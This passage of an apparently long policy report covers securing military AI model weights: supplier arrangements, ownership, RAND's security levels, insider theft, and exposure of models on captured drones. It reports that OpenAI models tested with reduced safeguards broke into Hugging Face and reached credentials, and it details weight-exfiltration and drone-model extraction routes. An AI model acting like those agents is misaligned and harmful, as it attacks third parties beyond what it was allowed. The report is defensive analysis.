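| Service on the supplier's servers | The supplier, unless the contract fixes the version | The supplier; the state can only test the answers | The supplier, at once | The supplier's staff, or anyone who breaks into its servers |
| Sealed copy on a classified network | The supplier trains a new version; the state decides whether to install it | The supplier knows how it trained the model; the state can test its copy in private | The state or its cloud contractor | The supplier, the cloud contractor, or insiders on the network |
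| Full delivery of weights and code | The state, if it has the engineers and data | The state | The state | The supplier, the state, and every contractor that receives a copy |
| Open-weight model run by the state | The state, for its own copy | Anyone can study the weights, though often not the training data | The state, for its own copy | The original is already public; the state's own changes can still leak |

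OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is closer to the first arrangement. It allows only cloud deployment, and OpenAI runs the safety software itself. A cloud can be separate from the public internet. In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on servers that a customer can keep in its own building with no outside connection.

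The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic looks odd beside OpenAI's terms, which let OpenAI run its own safety software. Claude Gov came with a monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Running its own safety software gives OpenAI more day-to-day influence over a model than that tool gave Anthropic. If the Pentagon's main fear had been that a company could interfere with a working model, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more.

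A military with a sealed copy of a model still depends partly on its supplier. Anthropic could not switch off the Claude that the Pentagon had, but it could decline to provide the next one, and the old copy would fall further behind each year. Full delivery of the weights and training code solves this only if the government has a machine-learning team that can train models. Without one, the government must guard the weights and code but cannot improve the model.

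Open-weight models give the state the most independence from their developers, but American contractors can use only some of them. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act bars contractors from using AI from companies under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control in their Pentagon work. This excludes many capable open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish a large share of the best ones.

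### Who owns a model trained for the military

Having a copy of a model does not in itself give the government the right to change it or pass it on. Under the Pentagon's standard clauses, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid for its development. If the government paid for everything, it normally gets unlimited rights to copy, alter and share the software. If both sides paid, it can usually do so for government purposes. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower, and for a commercial product it generally accepts the company's ordinary licence.

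These rules were easier to apply to conventional programs, which engineers can divide into parts. Suppose a company spends $20 million training a vision model, and the Army then pays it $500,000 to fine-tune the model on footage of enemy vehicles. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the file, so nobody can identify the part the Army paid for. The Army could argue that it paid to develop the finished weights, and the company could reply that nearly all of their value existed before the fine-tuning.

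National Law Review warns contractors about this claim, and about a related risk for companies that use one base model for both commercial and government work. Mixed funding could lead the government to assert unlimited rights even if the company had invested heavily in the base model. The regulations give no clear answer in either case, so the parties have to settle ownership in the contract. A company that leaves it out takes a large risk with its most valuable file.

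One practical solution is to fine-tune the model without altering its original weights and store the changes in a small add-on file. The Army could own the add-on and license the original weights. This would also help security, because a thief who got only the add-on would not have a working model.

Ownership also affects how widely the weights spread. A government with unlimited rights can give a model to a competing contractor for repairs or improvements, which keeps prices down and protects the government if the first supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws. But the weights are then stored on another company's network as well. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon had published a coherent strategy for acquiring such rights, but pursued it through threats and punishment in the Anthropic dispute. Other developers may respond by asking for stricter terms before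 they hand anything over.

### Making models replaceable

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a way to use commercial models without letting their suppliers set the limits of military action. By "decision sovereignty" they mean that the state keeps control of six things:

- which outputs may inform which operations
- which model handles each task
- which version runs, and when it changes
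- what the system refuses to do, and when it passes a question to someone senior
- the records of what happened
- the final approval of any action

They point out that a supplier can erode this control without ill will. It may write restrictions into the model or its terms, update the model in ways that change its answers, withdraw it, or leave users unable to find out why the model refused a request. Officers may also get used to working within one product's limits.

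In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models only analyse. State-owned software first receives each request, records where the data came from and chooses a model. The model returns its answer in a standard format, so the rest of the system works the same way whichever company supplied the model. State-owned software then checks the answer against the military's rules and sends it to human reviewers, and nothing happens until an authorised person approves the answer. If a supplier withdraws its model, the system switches to another or falls back to a simpler mode. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

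That is a sensible question to ask before signing a contract, and the Pentagon would have been in a stronger position in February 2026 if it could have answered yes. But Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual and untested, and they leave out the internal methods of the proprietary framework behind it. Even with a common format, staff would need retraining each time the model changed, which would probably be harder than adopting the format.

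State-owned software also cannot undo what a supplier has trained into the weights. It can detect a refusal and send the question to another model, but this helps only if that model answers. The design settles the original dispute in the government's favour, since the state would write all the rules. The state's own restraint would be the only protection against the mass surveillance that Anthropic worries about.

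### More copies to guard

A state that becomes more independent of its suppliers tends to hold more copies of their models. With a hosted service, the weights may exist only in the supplier's data centres, where one security team can watch them. With a sealed copy, the weights are also on a classified network run by a cloud operator. Full delivery can spread them to test sites, backup servers, repair contractors and allied forces, any of which might have a careless administrator or someone willing to take a bribe. If the state builds a system with replaceable models and uses three suppliers, it has three sets of weights to protect, plus its own software. The software's records of questions and answers might interest a foreign spy more than the models do.

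The number of copies is only a rough guide to the risk of theft, because some are much easier to reach than others. RAND's security levels for model weights are a better way to compare the protection at each site. An isolated military network is harder to break into from abroad than a company's internet-facing servers, and a foreign state is the likely thief of a frontier model kept on one. An armed group would have trouble getting in and even more trouble running the model. It has a better chance with a small model that a government has shared with several contractors and a foreign partner, particularly if one of them stores it on an ordinary office computer.

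The right arrangement therefore depends on the model. For an assistant that helps staff officers with planning, sealed copies from two suppliers would give the Pentagon most of the independence it wants without requiring it to own either model. The case for full delivery is strong for a drone model, because the army will need to keep retraining it, perhaps long after the original company has gone. But the training code and footage can stay at one well-guarded site, and only the finished model has to go to the front.

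## RAND's five security levels for model weights

Most of the vocabulary that companies and officials use to discuss the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The study lists the ways a thief might steal a frontier model, sorts possible thieves by their resources, and describes five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. The levels are non-binding guidance. They are useful for military AI because they specify which attackers could steal a model, which is more precise than calling it secure or insecure.

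### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 methods that could help a thief reach a model's weights. They sorted these into nine categories. Several categories cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others cover tampering with a supplier's equipment, bribing or blackmailing staff, planting a spy as a job candidate, and getting into the building. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods in real operations, though not necessarily against AI companies.

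A company with strong network defences can still lose its model to a bribed administrator or through a forgotten backup, so RAND's security levels combine technical measures with guards, locks and staff vetting.

RAND also sorted attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, and RAND used these estimates to assign protections to each security level. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for well-resourced state agencies, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out defences against those eight.

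The table combines RAND's levels with its definitions of the attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full. Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, regular software updates, basic access controls |
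| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a record of every access, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | A few central copies, access by few people, software that makes copying difficult, background checks |
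| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, no phones or memory sticks near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, supervised access for everyone, protection like that for top secret material |

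SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice for any technology company. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, designers must assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access. They therefore need independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND calls for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

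In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It said companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

SL3 includes everything in CMMC Level 3, the strictest level of the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors. A contractor at that level would still meet only part of SL3, because RAND adds measures designed specifically for weights.

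### Few copies and few people

At SL2, researchers may copy a model to another server for an experiment if the company tracks the copy and protects it properly. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central locations, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy.

RAND also wants to stop staff from reading the weights file directly, since anyone who can read it can copy it. It suggests three ways for them to work without this access:

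- They can use approved functions that run or train the model without revealing its weights.
- They can run any program they like on the server that holds the weights, but the server sends very little data out.
- They can work freely with the weights in a closed room, on computers with no outside connection, and take no electronic devices in or out.

RAND's example limits are 100 people for the second arrangement, 50 for the third, and 20 people who can make copies. Some experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. One difficulty is that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so to restrict access a company would have to rebuild or replace those tools.

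These numbers make sense for a large AI laboratory but are a poor fit for the imagined drone supplier with forty employees. The supplier could give every employee access to the weights in a closed room and still be under the limit of 50. It would do better to base its limit on the number of engineers who need the file, which might be three or four.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data gives the security team time to notice a theft. The amount of time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection.

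Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a normal speed for an office network, it takes about 2.2 hours to send. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file. Researchers showed in 2026 that an attacker willing to accept slow decompression could shrink a large language model's weights to a sixteenth of their size or less with little loss of quality.

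| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| Drone vision model | 10 megabytes | Under a tenth of a second | 8 seconds |

Fourteen hours is roughly one night, so a limit of 10 megabits per second is too loose. RAND suggests much tighter limits. At SL4, the hardware would let out no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to steal the uncompressed model, or 15 months with 16-fold compression. RAND expects some compression and advises companies to plan as if the file were at least ten times smaller than its uncompressed size.

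The experts disagreed about whether companies could operate under such a limit. For a 1-terabyte model, 5 percent is 50 gigabytes a year, or around 8 billion words of plain text. A popular public chatbot would use this up very quickly, but an assistant for 10,000 staff on a classified network could give each of them more than 3,000 words of answers every working day. That would be enough for people asking questions, though probably not for AI agents that write code all day.

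This defence does not work for the drone model. Five percent of its 10 megabytes is 500 kilobytes a year, less than a single phone photograph, and no engineer could work under that limit. One of RAND's examples for SL3 allows a more practical 400 kilobytes an hour, but at that rate a thief could copy out the whole model in 25 hours. RAND warned that these limits might stop working if much smaller models gained dangerous abilities. A narrow targeting model already fits that description, so its owner has to rely on encryption, isolated computers and careful control over who can open the file.

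### Confidential computing and sealed hardware

Ordinary encryption protects model weights while they are stored or sent over a network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder or dishonest administrator with enough control over the machine can then copy them.

Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. That hardware creates the encryption key, never releases it, and runs only programs that auditors have checked and signed. Those programs can send out the model's answers but not the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In 2024, though, the versions available for AI chips were immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

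This would suit a model that a supplier installs on a classified network, because the people running the network could use the model but not copy it. However, if the supplier alone decided which programs the hardware accepted, the military could not retrain the model or study its weights without the supplier's permission. That would revive the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who controls a deployed model.

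RAND also recommended a device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit in which a bank keeps its cryptographic keys. The bank's computers can use the keys through the unit but cannot read them. An equivalent for AI would hold the weights and release only the model's outputs. It would be much harder to build, because a key is tiny, while the weights of a frontier model fill the memory of many chips. The seal would have to cover all of those chips and the connections between them.

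Interest in both ideas has continued. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank improvements in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells testing and audits and could profit from some of the paper's other recommendations, but it does not sell sealed hardware. Engineers still have to "design and build" the module, so militaries cannot yet count on it to protect their models.

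Physical protection is especially important to armed forces because an enemy might overrun a base and carry the servers away.

### Where armed groups fall on the scale

RAND puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, alongside major criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. By that classification, SL3 should stop them. But RAND scores each class by its most capable member, so the scores are a poor guide to what a typical armed group can do.

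Most armed groups probably belong in OC1 or OC2. An outside attacker in OC3 has up to $1 million, ten experienced professionals and a large existing set of hacking tools and servers. An insurgent army that taxes a territory could raise the money. It would have more trouble recruiting the professionals, who can usually earn more from ordinary cybercrime with less risk of being killed.

A group could also reach OC3 with the help of one employee, who need not sympathise with its cause. RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them, and that a recruiter can hide who he works for by telling a story that fits the employee's beliefs. Armed groups have much more experience with threats than with breaking into data centres. They could most easily threaten people near home, such as a computer administrator in a partner country's army, and would find it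 much harder to reach an engineer in San Francisco. A government that shares a model with a partner in a war zone should therefore give as much attention to the safety of the partner's staff as to its firewalls.

The owner needs SL4 or SL5 to prevent a state sponsor from stealing the weights on a group's behalf. A sponsor that stole a frontier model would have reasons to keep it to itself, since sharing it could expose the theft and give the group an ability that the sponsor could not take back. Giving the group a drone with a small targeting model already installed would be less risky for the sponsor.

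AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on their own, could raise a group's capacity even without a sponsor. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with deliberately reduced safeguards broke into the hosting site Hugging Face and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but did not report any theft of model weights.

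The breach exposes a weakness in RAND's scale, which rates attackers largely by how many skilled people they have and how long those people work. A small group with a capable agent could do some of the work of a professional team in a few days. The group would still need servers to run the stolen weights, and either an open-weight model that will carry out attacks or a way around a closed model's safeguards. An agent cannot threaten an administrator's family or carry a server out of a building, but it could move a group from OC2 towards OC3 for attacks over a network. A supplier that chose SL2 because it expected only small, unskilled groups should now aim for SL3.

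### Why know-how is harder to isolate

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the RAND framework to "algorithmic insights", their term for know-how about building AI systems. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 methods of theft, 38 from the earlier work and six new ones. The new methods include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from people who have left the company.

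A company can keep weights on a few servers because most of its staff can use a model without opening the file. But engineers cannot improve a training method without knowing what it is, and some of the most valuable ideas are easy to explain. An AI coding assistant can also leak these ideas by showing restricted code to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing the work so that each person knows only the part they need. At the second of their five levels, this is an informal habit of not sharing sensitive research too widely. At the third, the company keeps formal lists of who may know what. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and the company forbids remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel and may provide living quarters on site. They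 acknowledge that compartmentalisation is particularly difficult in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

Stolen know-how and stolen weights are useful to different people. Weights provide a working model at once, while a training method can improve every model its holder builds afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers. Such methods can be very valuable to a state. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An armed group that could not use these methods itself could still sell them.

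A military supplier can keep the main copy of its source code on a guarded server, as it would with weights, but programmers have to read and change the code every day. Splitting up the code helps, because the engineer who improves the vision software does not need the code that connects it to the warhead.

### The Google engineer who took trade secrets

Publicly confirmed thefts of weights are scarce, and one of the best-documented insider cases in AI involves know-how rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's systems between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

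In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Business Today (2026) reports that the judge set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

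Google had given Ding access as part of his job, so he did not need to break in. SL3 includes several measures against this kind of theft, such as automatic alerts for unusual transfers, regular screening of people with sensitive access, and an easy way for staff to report a worrying colleague. Reporting could help, since RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest.

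The courts offer weaker protection. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received less than one year in total. A longer sentence might deter the next engineer, but it would deter a committed member of an armed group less, and it would not recover what Ding had copied.

### What AI developers promise and what they achieve

Leading developers promise stronger security for more dangerous models. Several already had such policies when RAND published its levels in 2024, but without concrete security plans. Some have since become more specific. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter standard to its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers and included limits on outgoing data. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities.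 After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a plan to tighten network access in its research systems, confine the programs that run there, and test and monitor its defences more closely. These promises are mostly voluntary, and the companies can revise them.

Outsiders have little evidence with which to check developers' security levels. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* in May that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were still much further behind. She helps lead a task force of about 40 people that wants American companies to be able to reach SL5, so she has unusual access to the industry but also a reason to stress its shortcomings. She described this as her own estimate, and no newer public rating appears to have replaced it.

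If she was right, the typical frontier developer in 2025 could probably keep out most armed groups but not a determined insider or a capable state. The Pentagon may well vet staff and isolate the copies on its classified networks better than the company that trained the model does, which would give a thief good reason to go after the company's copy.

### Should AI companies have military-grade security?

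In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the government should treat the most advanced AI laboratories like private nuclear facilities. Low-risk models would remain largely unregulated. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and rules that treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The government would share the cost. He wants to act now mainly because secure buildings and supply chains take years to prepare, while models improve within months.

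Arnold is mainly worried about China. He cites a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI found weaknesses at every stage of model development, including ways to paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Almost any armed group could afford such an attack. It could cut soldiers off from a model that runs in the data centre, though it would not give the group the model.

Companies already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, as opponents of new rules point out, but a company bears only part of the damage if someone uses its stolen model against soldiers or civilians. It will tend to base its security spending on what the model is worth to its business, which may be much less than the model's security is worth to the country.

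The objections about cost and speed are stronger, and some come from people who want better security. Thiergart says that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a guarded site in the desert. Even modest restrictions slow research. Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was adding controls after the breach "at the cost of research velocity".

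How much security is justified depends on who might steal the weights. SL3 should be enough against armed groups acting alone, and large developers can reach it without becoming military organisations. The main reason to go further is the threat from hostile states, including those that might pass a stolen model to a group they support. The case for doing so is strongest for frontier models that the military relies on. The government could begin by paying for secure data centres and faster vetting of the small number of people who can copy those weights.

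RAND's example of SL3 includes a security team of at least two dozen people, which would be impractical for a small military supplier such as a drone company with forty employees. The supplier could instead pay a larger company to protect its weights, or use secure government servers if the Pentagon offered them.

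## The Hornet drone that Russia captured in 2026

RAND's measures for protecting weights are designed for computers in buildings that the owner controls. An army that puts a model in an attack drone gives up physical control of the computer at launch. The best-known recent example is the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine flies against Russian supply trucks. By May 2026 Russian forces had captured and dismantled one, and a press report said they had the hardware but not the software that makes it effective. In December a Russian drone designer said his engineers had broken into the software too. There is little evidence for either claim.

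The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone that flies into its target and explodes. It has a wingspan of 2.2 metres and weighs about 15 kilograms. Reports name its maker as either Perennial Autonomy or Swift Beat, and link both companies to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, explains that the drone navigates partly by camera and marks possible targets on the operator's screen. The operator picks one, and the drone can then steer itself over the last 300 to 500 metres even if jamming cuts the radio link. Like the V2U, it therefore needs an on-board model.

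The maker publishes no specifications, and estimates of the price run from under €5,000 to $12,000. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* puts it at $5,000 to $10,000. At that price Ukraine can afford to use very large numbers of Hornets. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine had launched over 10,000 of them in three months, so Russia has plenty of wreckage to study (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

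### The claim that Russia had only the hardware

Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* states in its headline that Russia captured the drone "without software that makes it work". The article cites the news site Defense Express for the capture and another site, Defence Blog, for a price of $5,000 to $12,000, but it gives no source for the statement about software. It also does not say that anyone had examined the captured drone's memory, or that the memory was blank, encrypted or destroyed. It only argues that the maker's software gives the Hornet its advantage, so capturing an airframe does not transfer that advantage.

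The Hornet is probably effective because of its software. But the recognition model is on board, so anyone who captures a Hornet intact also has a copy of the model in some form. The article supports only the claim that, as of May, nobody had publicly shown Russia reading or using that copy.

Russian specialists had learned a good deal about the hardware. They had been identifying Hornet fragments since an early strike in the Donetsk region, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Says New US-Linked Drone Used in Ukrainian Attack for First Time*. Shumlianskyi draws on Russian analyses of many wrecks, which identify the motor, battery cells, cameras, satellite receiver and radio bands. The examiners also drew conclusions from the drone's behaviour. For instance, some Hornets had switched from vehicles to infantry, which suggested that soldiers might be on the target list. Shumlianskyi mentions no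 recovered code or weights. This is consistent with the claim in May, although an army that had read the code would have good reason not to reveal it.

### What Russia has claimed since

The first report of an intact capture came from a poor source, the tabloid site RuNews24.ru. In July its *Вскрытие «Хорнета» шокировало* (2026) claimed that Russian jamming had brought down a Hornet undamaged and that engineers had opened it up.

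More specific claims came from Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of the Center for Complex Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone organisation. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports his account from October. He said that the Hornet flies from a known starting point on a set heading for a set distance. He said it then turns along a road its operators chose in advance, switches on its recognition system, and searches for the types of object in its database. Kuzyakin called these preset algorithms and denied that the drone had "smart AI". But software that recognises vehicles in camera images is almost certainly a trained model, even if people plan the route beforehand. Someone could have worked out much of this description by watching Hornets fly and examining the wrecks.

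Kuzyakin went much further on 6 December, when he told the state news agency TASS that the centre had opened the Hornet's "brains", as Миронов (2026) reports in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*. He said that engineers put them into a "cybernetic sleep", in which the drone flew simulated missions and attacked simulated targets until its workings were clear, and that they gained access to protocols and data libraries used by the Ukrainian army. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) adds that the centre wanted to learn from the American developers' mistakes as well as their achievements.

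Kuzyakin offered no code, pictures or test results to support this. His centre makes its own combat drones, according to EurAsian Times' *Lucky Break For Moscow!*, so it benefits from a reputation for beating American technology. "Data libraries" could mean the recognition model, a list of targets, stored maps or ordinary software components.

Still, the method he describes is plausible. If a captured computer starts up, it may decrypt its own software, and engineers could then show it artificial camera pictures and watch how it responds. They could find out which vehicles it recognises and which disguises fool it without reading the weights. That knowledge would help Russia protect its trucks, but it would not give Russia a model to install in its own drones.

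Russia does not appear to have copied the software. On the day of Kuzyakin's announcement, the military analyst Yuri Knutov said the break-in would allow Russia to copy American technology, which implies that it had not yet done so (Lenta.ru, *В России высказались о копировании технологий США*, 2026). Lenta.ru's *В зоне СВО появился «Антихорнет»* (2026) reports that a Russian jammer called Antihornet had reached the front by 1 December. But a jammer's designers mainly need to know which radio signals the drone uses, and the wrecks had already revealed those.

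### What Ukraine learned from Russian drones

Ukraine has published more about the Russian drones it has examined. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* identifies the small Chinese computer in the V2U drone as a Leetop A203 with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. Nvidia sells Jetson modules for civilian products such as robots and smart cameras. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says Ukrainian analysts found enough computing power in the drone to run AI software, but none of the radio parts an operator would need to control it.

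In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency found the same Nvidia module in a new version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that the drone also had an infrared camera and an Iranian satellite navigation system that resists jamming. The agency concluded that the drone could compare camera images with stored models to choose a target.

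Discoveries like these show who supplied the parts, which helps a government enforce sanctions, and suggest what a drone might be able to do. But an examiner who finds a powerful chip on a burnt circuit board does not know what program it was running.

Investigators learned more from a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which recounts a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone's Jetson module was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said that they could view the terrain images it used for navigation and read the code that specified which objects to attack. The drone had probably been heading for propane tanks. Meduza (2026) reports that investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator.

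The Hornet's capture is the clearest public case of a captor reading the targeting software of an AI-guided weapon. The accounts do not explain why the module was unencrypted, though the system was experimental. Jetson Orin modules support encrypted storage, but the developer has to set it up.

Captured drones can also contain flight logs, camera footage and maps, which may show where a unit launches from or what else it plans to attack. An autonomous drone can also reveal tactics, which EurAsian Times points out are stored on its chips rather than in a pilot's head. It describes a jet-powered Ukrainian drone that sped up as it approached air defences. Kuzyakin's centre examined one of these drones and said it had passed on its findings to help develop countermeasures.

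No public report says that Ukraine copied the software of the V2U, Shahed or Molniya, so these cases don't show how long that would take. They do show that a state can learn enough to defend itself long before it can build a copy. For example, a city that knows a drone targets propane tanks can cover them, even if its engineers could never build the drone.

### Why a model on a drone is so exposed

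A thief who wants a model on a server has to work through a network that the owner can watch. If the owner spots strange behaviour, they can cut the connection and change the passwords. The owner of a captured drone can't see what the captor is doing, so the captor can spend months on the drone and try again after every failure. RAND's limits on outgoing data don't help once the captor has the whole computer.

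Encryption is also harder to use well on a drone. The drone often has to decrypt its model with no link to its base, so it must carry the key or a way to generate it. Designers can have the key erased when the power fails. This works well if the drone breaks apart on landing, but less well if it lands intact with its battery still running.

Russia's chance of recovering the model also grows with the number of drones it collects. Most Hornets explode, but suppose that Russia collects 1,000 wrecks and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a readable copy. The chance of getting at least one copy is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. One copy may be enough, because drones running the same software version would normally carry the same weights.

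### Anti-tamper measures

Anti-tamper measures are hardware and software features meant to stop someone who has a device from reading or altering its contents. Designers usually combine several because each has weaknesses.

| Measure | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Nobody can read the model file without the key | The drone has to decrypt the file to use it |
| Start-up checks | The computer runs only software that carries the maker's digital signature | They prevent changes to the software but do not hide it |
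| Key erasure | The device deletes its keys if it detects tampering or loss | Damage can stop the erasure from working, and a false alarm can disable the drone in flight |
| Keeping functions off the device | The captor cannot extract what was never on board | Anything the drone needs without a radio link has to be on board |
| Frequent updates | A captured model tells the enemy less about the current one | The old copy still works, especially against someone who has not adapted to it |

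Some designers also use explosives. The Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, according to Shumlianskyi. UNITED24 Media describes a cruder Russian attempt, a downed Molniya with a hidden charge meant to destroy its Starlink satellite terminal if anyone retrieved it. The main warhead had failed to go off and broken away on impact, and the hidden charge was still attached when Ukrainians found it. Explosives endanger whoever picks up the drone, but they don't reliably keep its technology secret.

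The most dependable measure is to keep valuable files off the drone. If the training code, labelled footage and test results stay on a guarded server, a captor who extracts the model from the drone still has to build everything needed to improve it.

Armies already have to retrain their recognition models to keep up with the enemy, so some of the updates require no extra work. Hornet's developers also change its hardware often in response to combat, so a wreck from the spring may be a poor guide to the drones used in the autumn.

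### The Pentagon's anti-tamper policy

The US military has had a formal anti-tamper policy since 1999. Its aim, under the Pentagon's Directive 5200.47E, issued in 2015, is to "prevent or delay" an enemy's exploitation of the most sensitive technology in a weapon. The Pentagon calls this technology critical program information, and it can include software algorithms. Programme managers must identify it and decide how to protect it, both in weapons for American forces and in export versions.

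Delaying an enemy does not require complete secrecy. Protection that holds for a year would be good enough for a targeting model that its owner replaces every three months, at least against an enemy who wants to fool the current version. It would be much less useful for a fighter aircraft whose design will stay in service for decades.

The policy has been hard to carry out. In 2004 GAO found that programme managers had trouble identifying their critical technologies, and that adding protection late in a project could raise costs and cause delays. A company that designs a cheap drone in a hurry is likely to have both problems.

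The cost of better protection is a particular problem for a weapon like the Hornet. If protection added $200 to each drone, equipping 10,000 drones would cost $2 million, enough to buy another 400 at $5,000 each. That seems a fair price for keeping the model secret for several months. But a commander who is short of drones might prefer the extra 400, and the enemy might read the model despite the protection.

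No public document shows whether the Hornet went through the Pentagon's anti-tamper process. The answer affects American forces too, because US Army personnel began training with the drone in May 2026.

### How well protection works on small computers

Published research gives good reason to doubt that encryption alone will keep a model secret. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 popular phone apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41 percent did not protect their models. The researchers used unsophisticated methods to extract models from 66 percent of the apps that did. Phone apps are an imperfect comparison, since a weapons designer has more reason to take care and can choose the hardware. But the result shows that a developer can encrypt a model and still leave it easy to take once the program is running.

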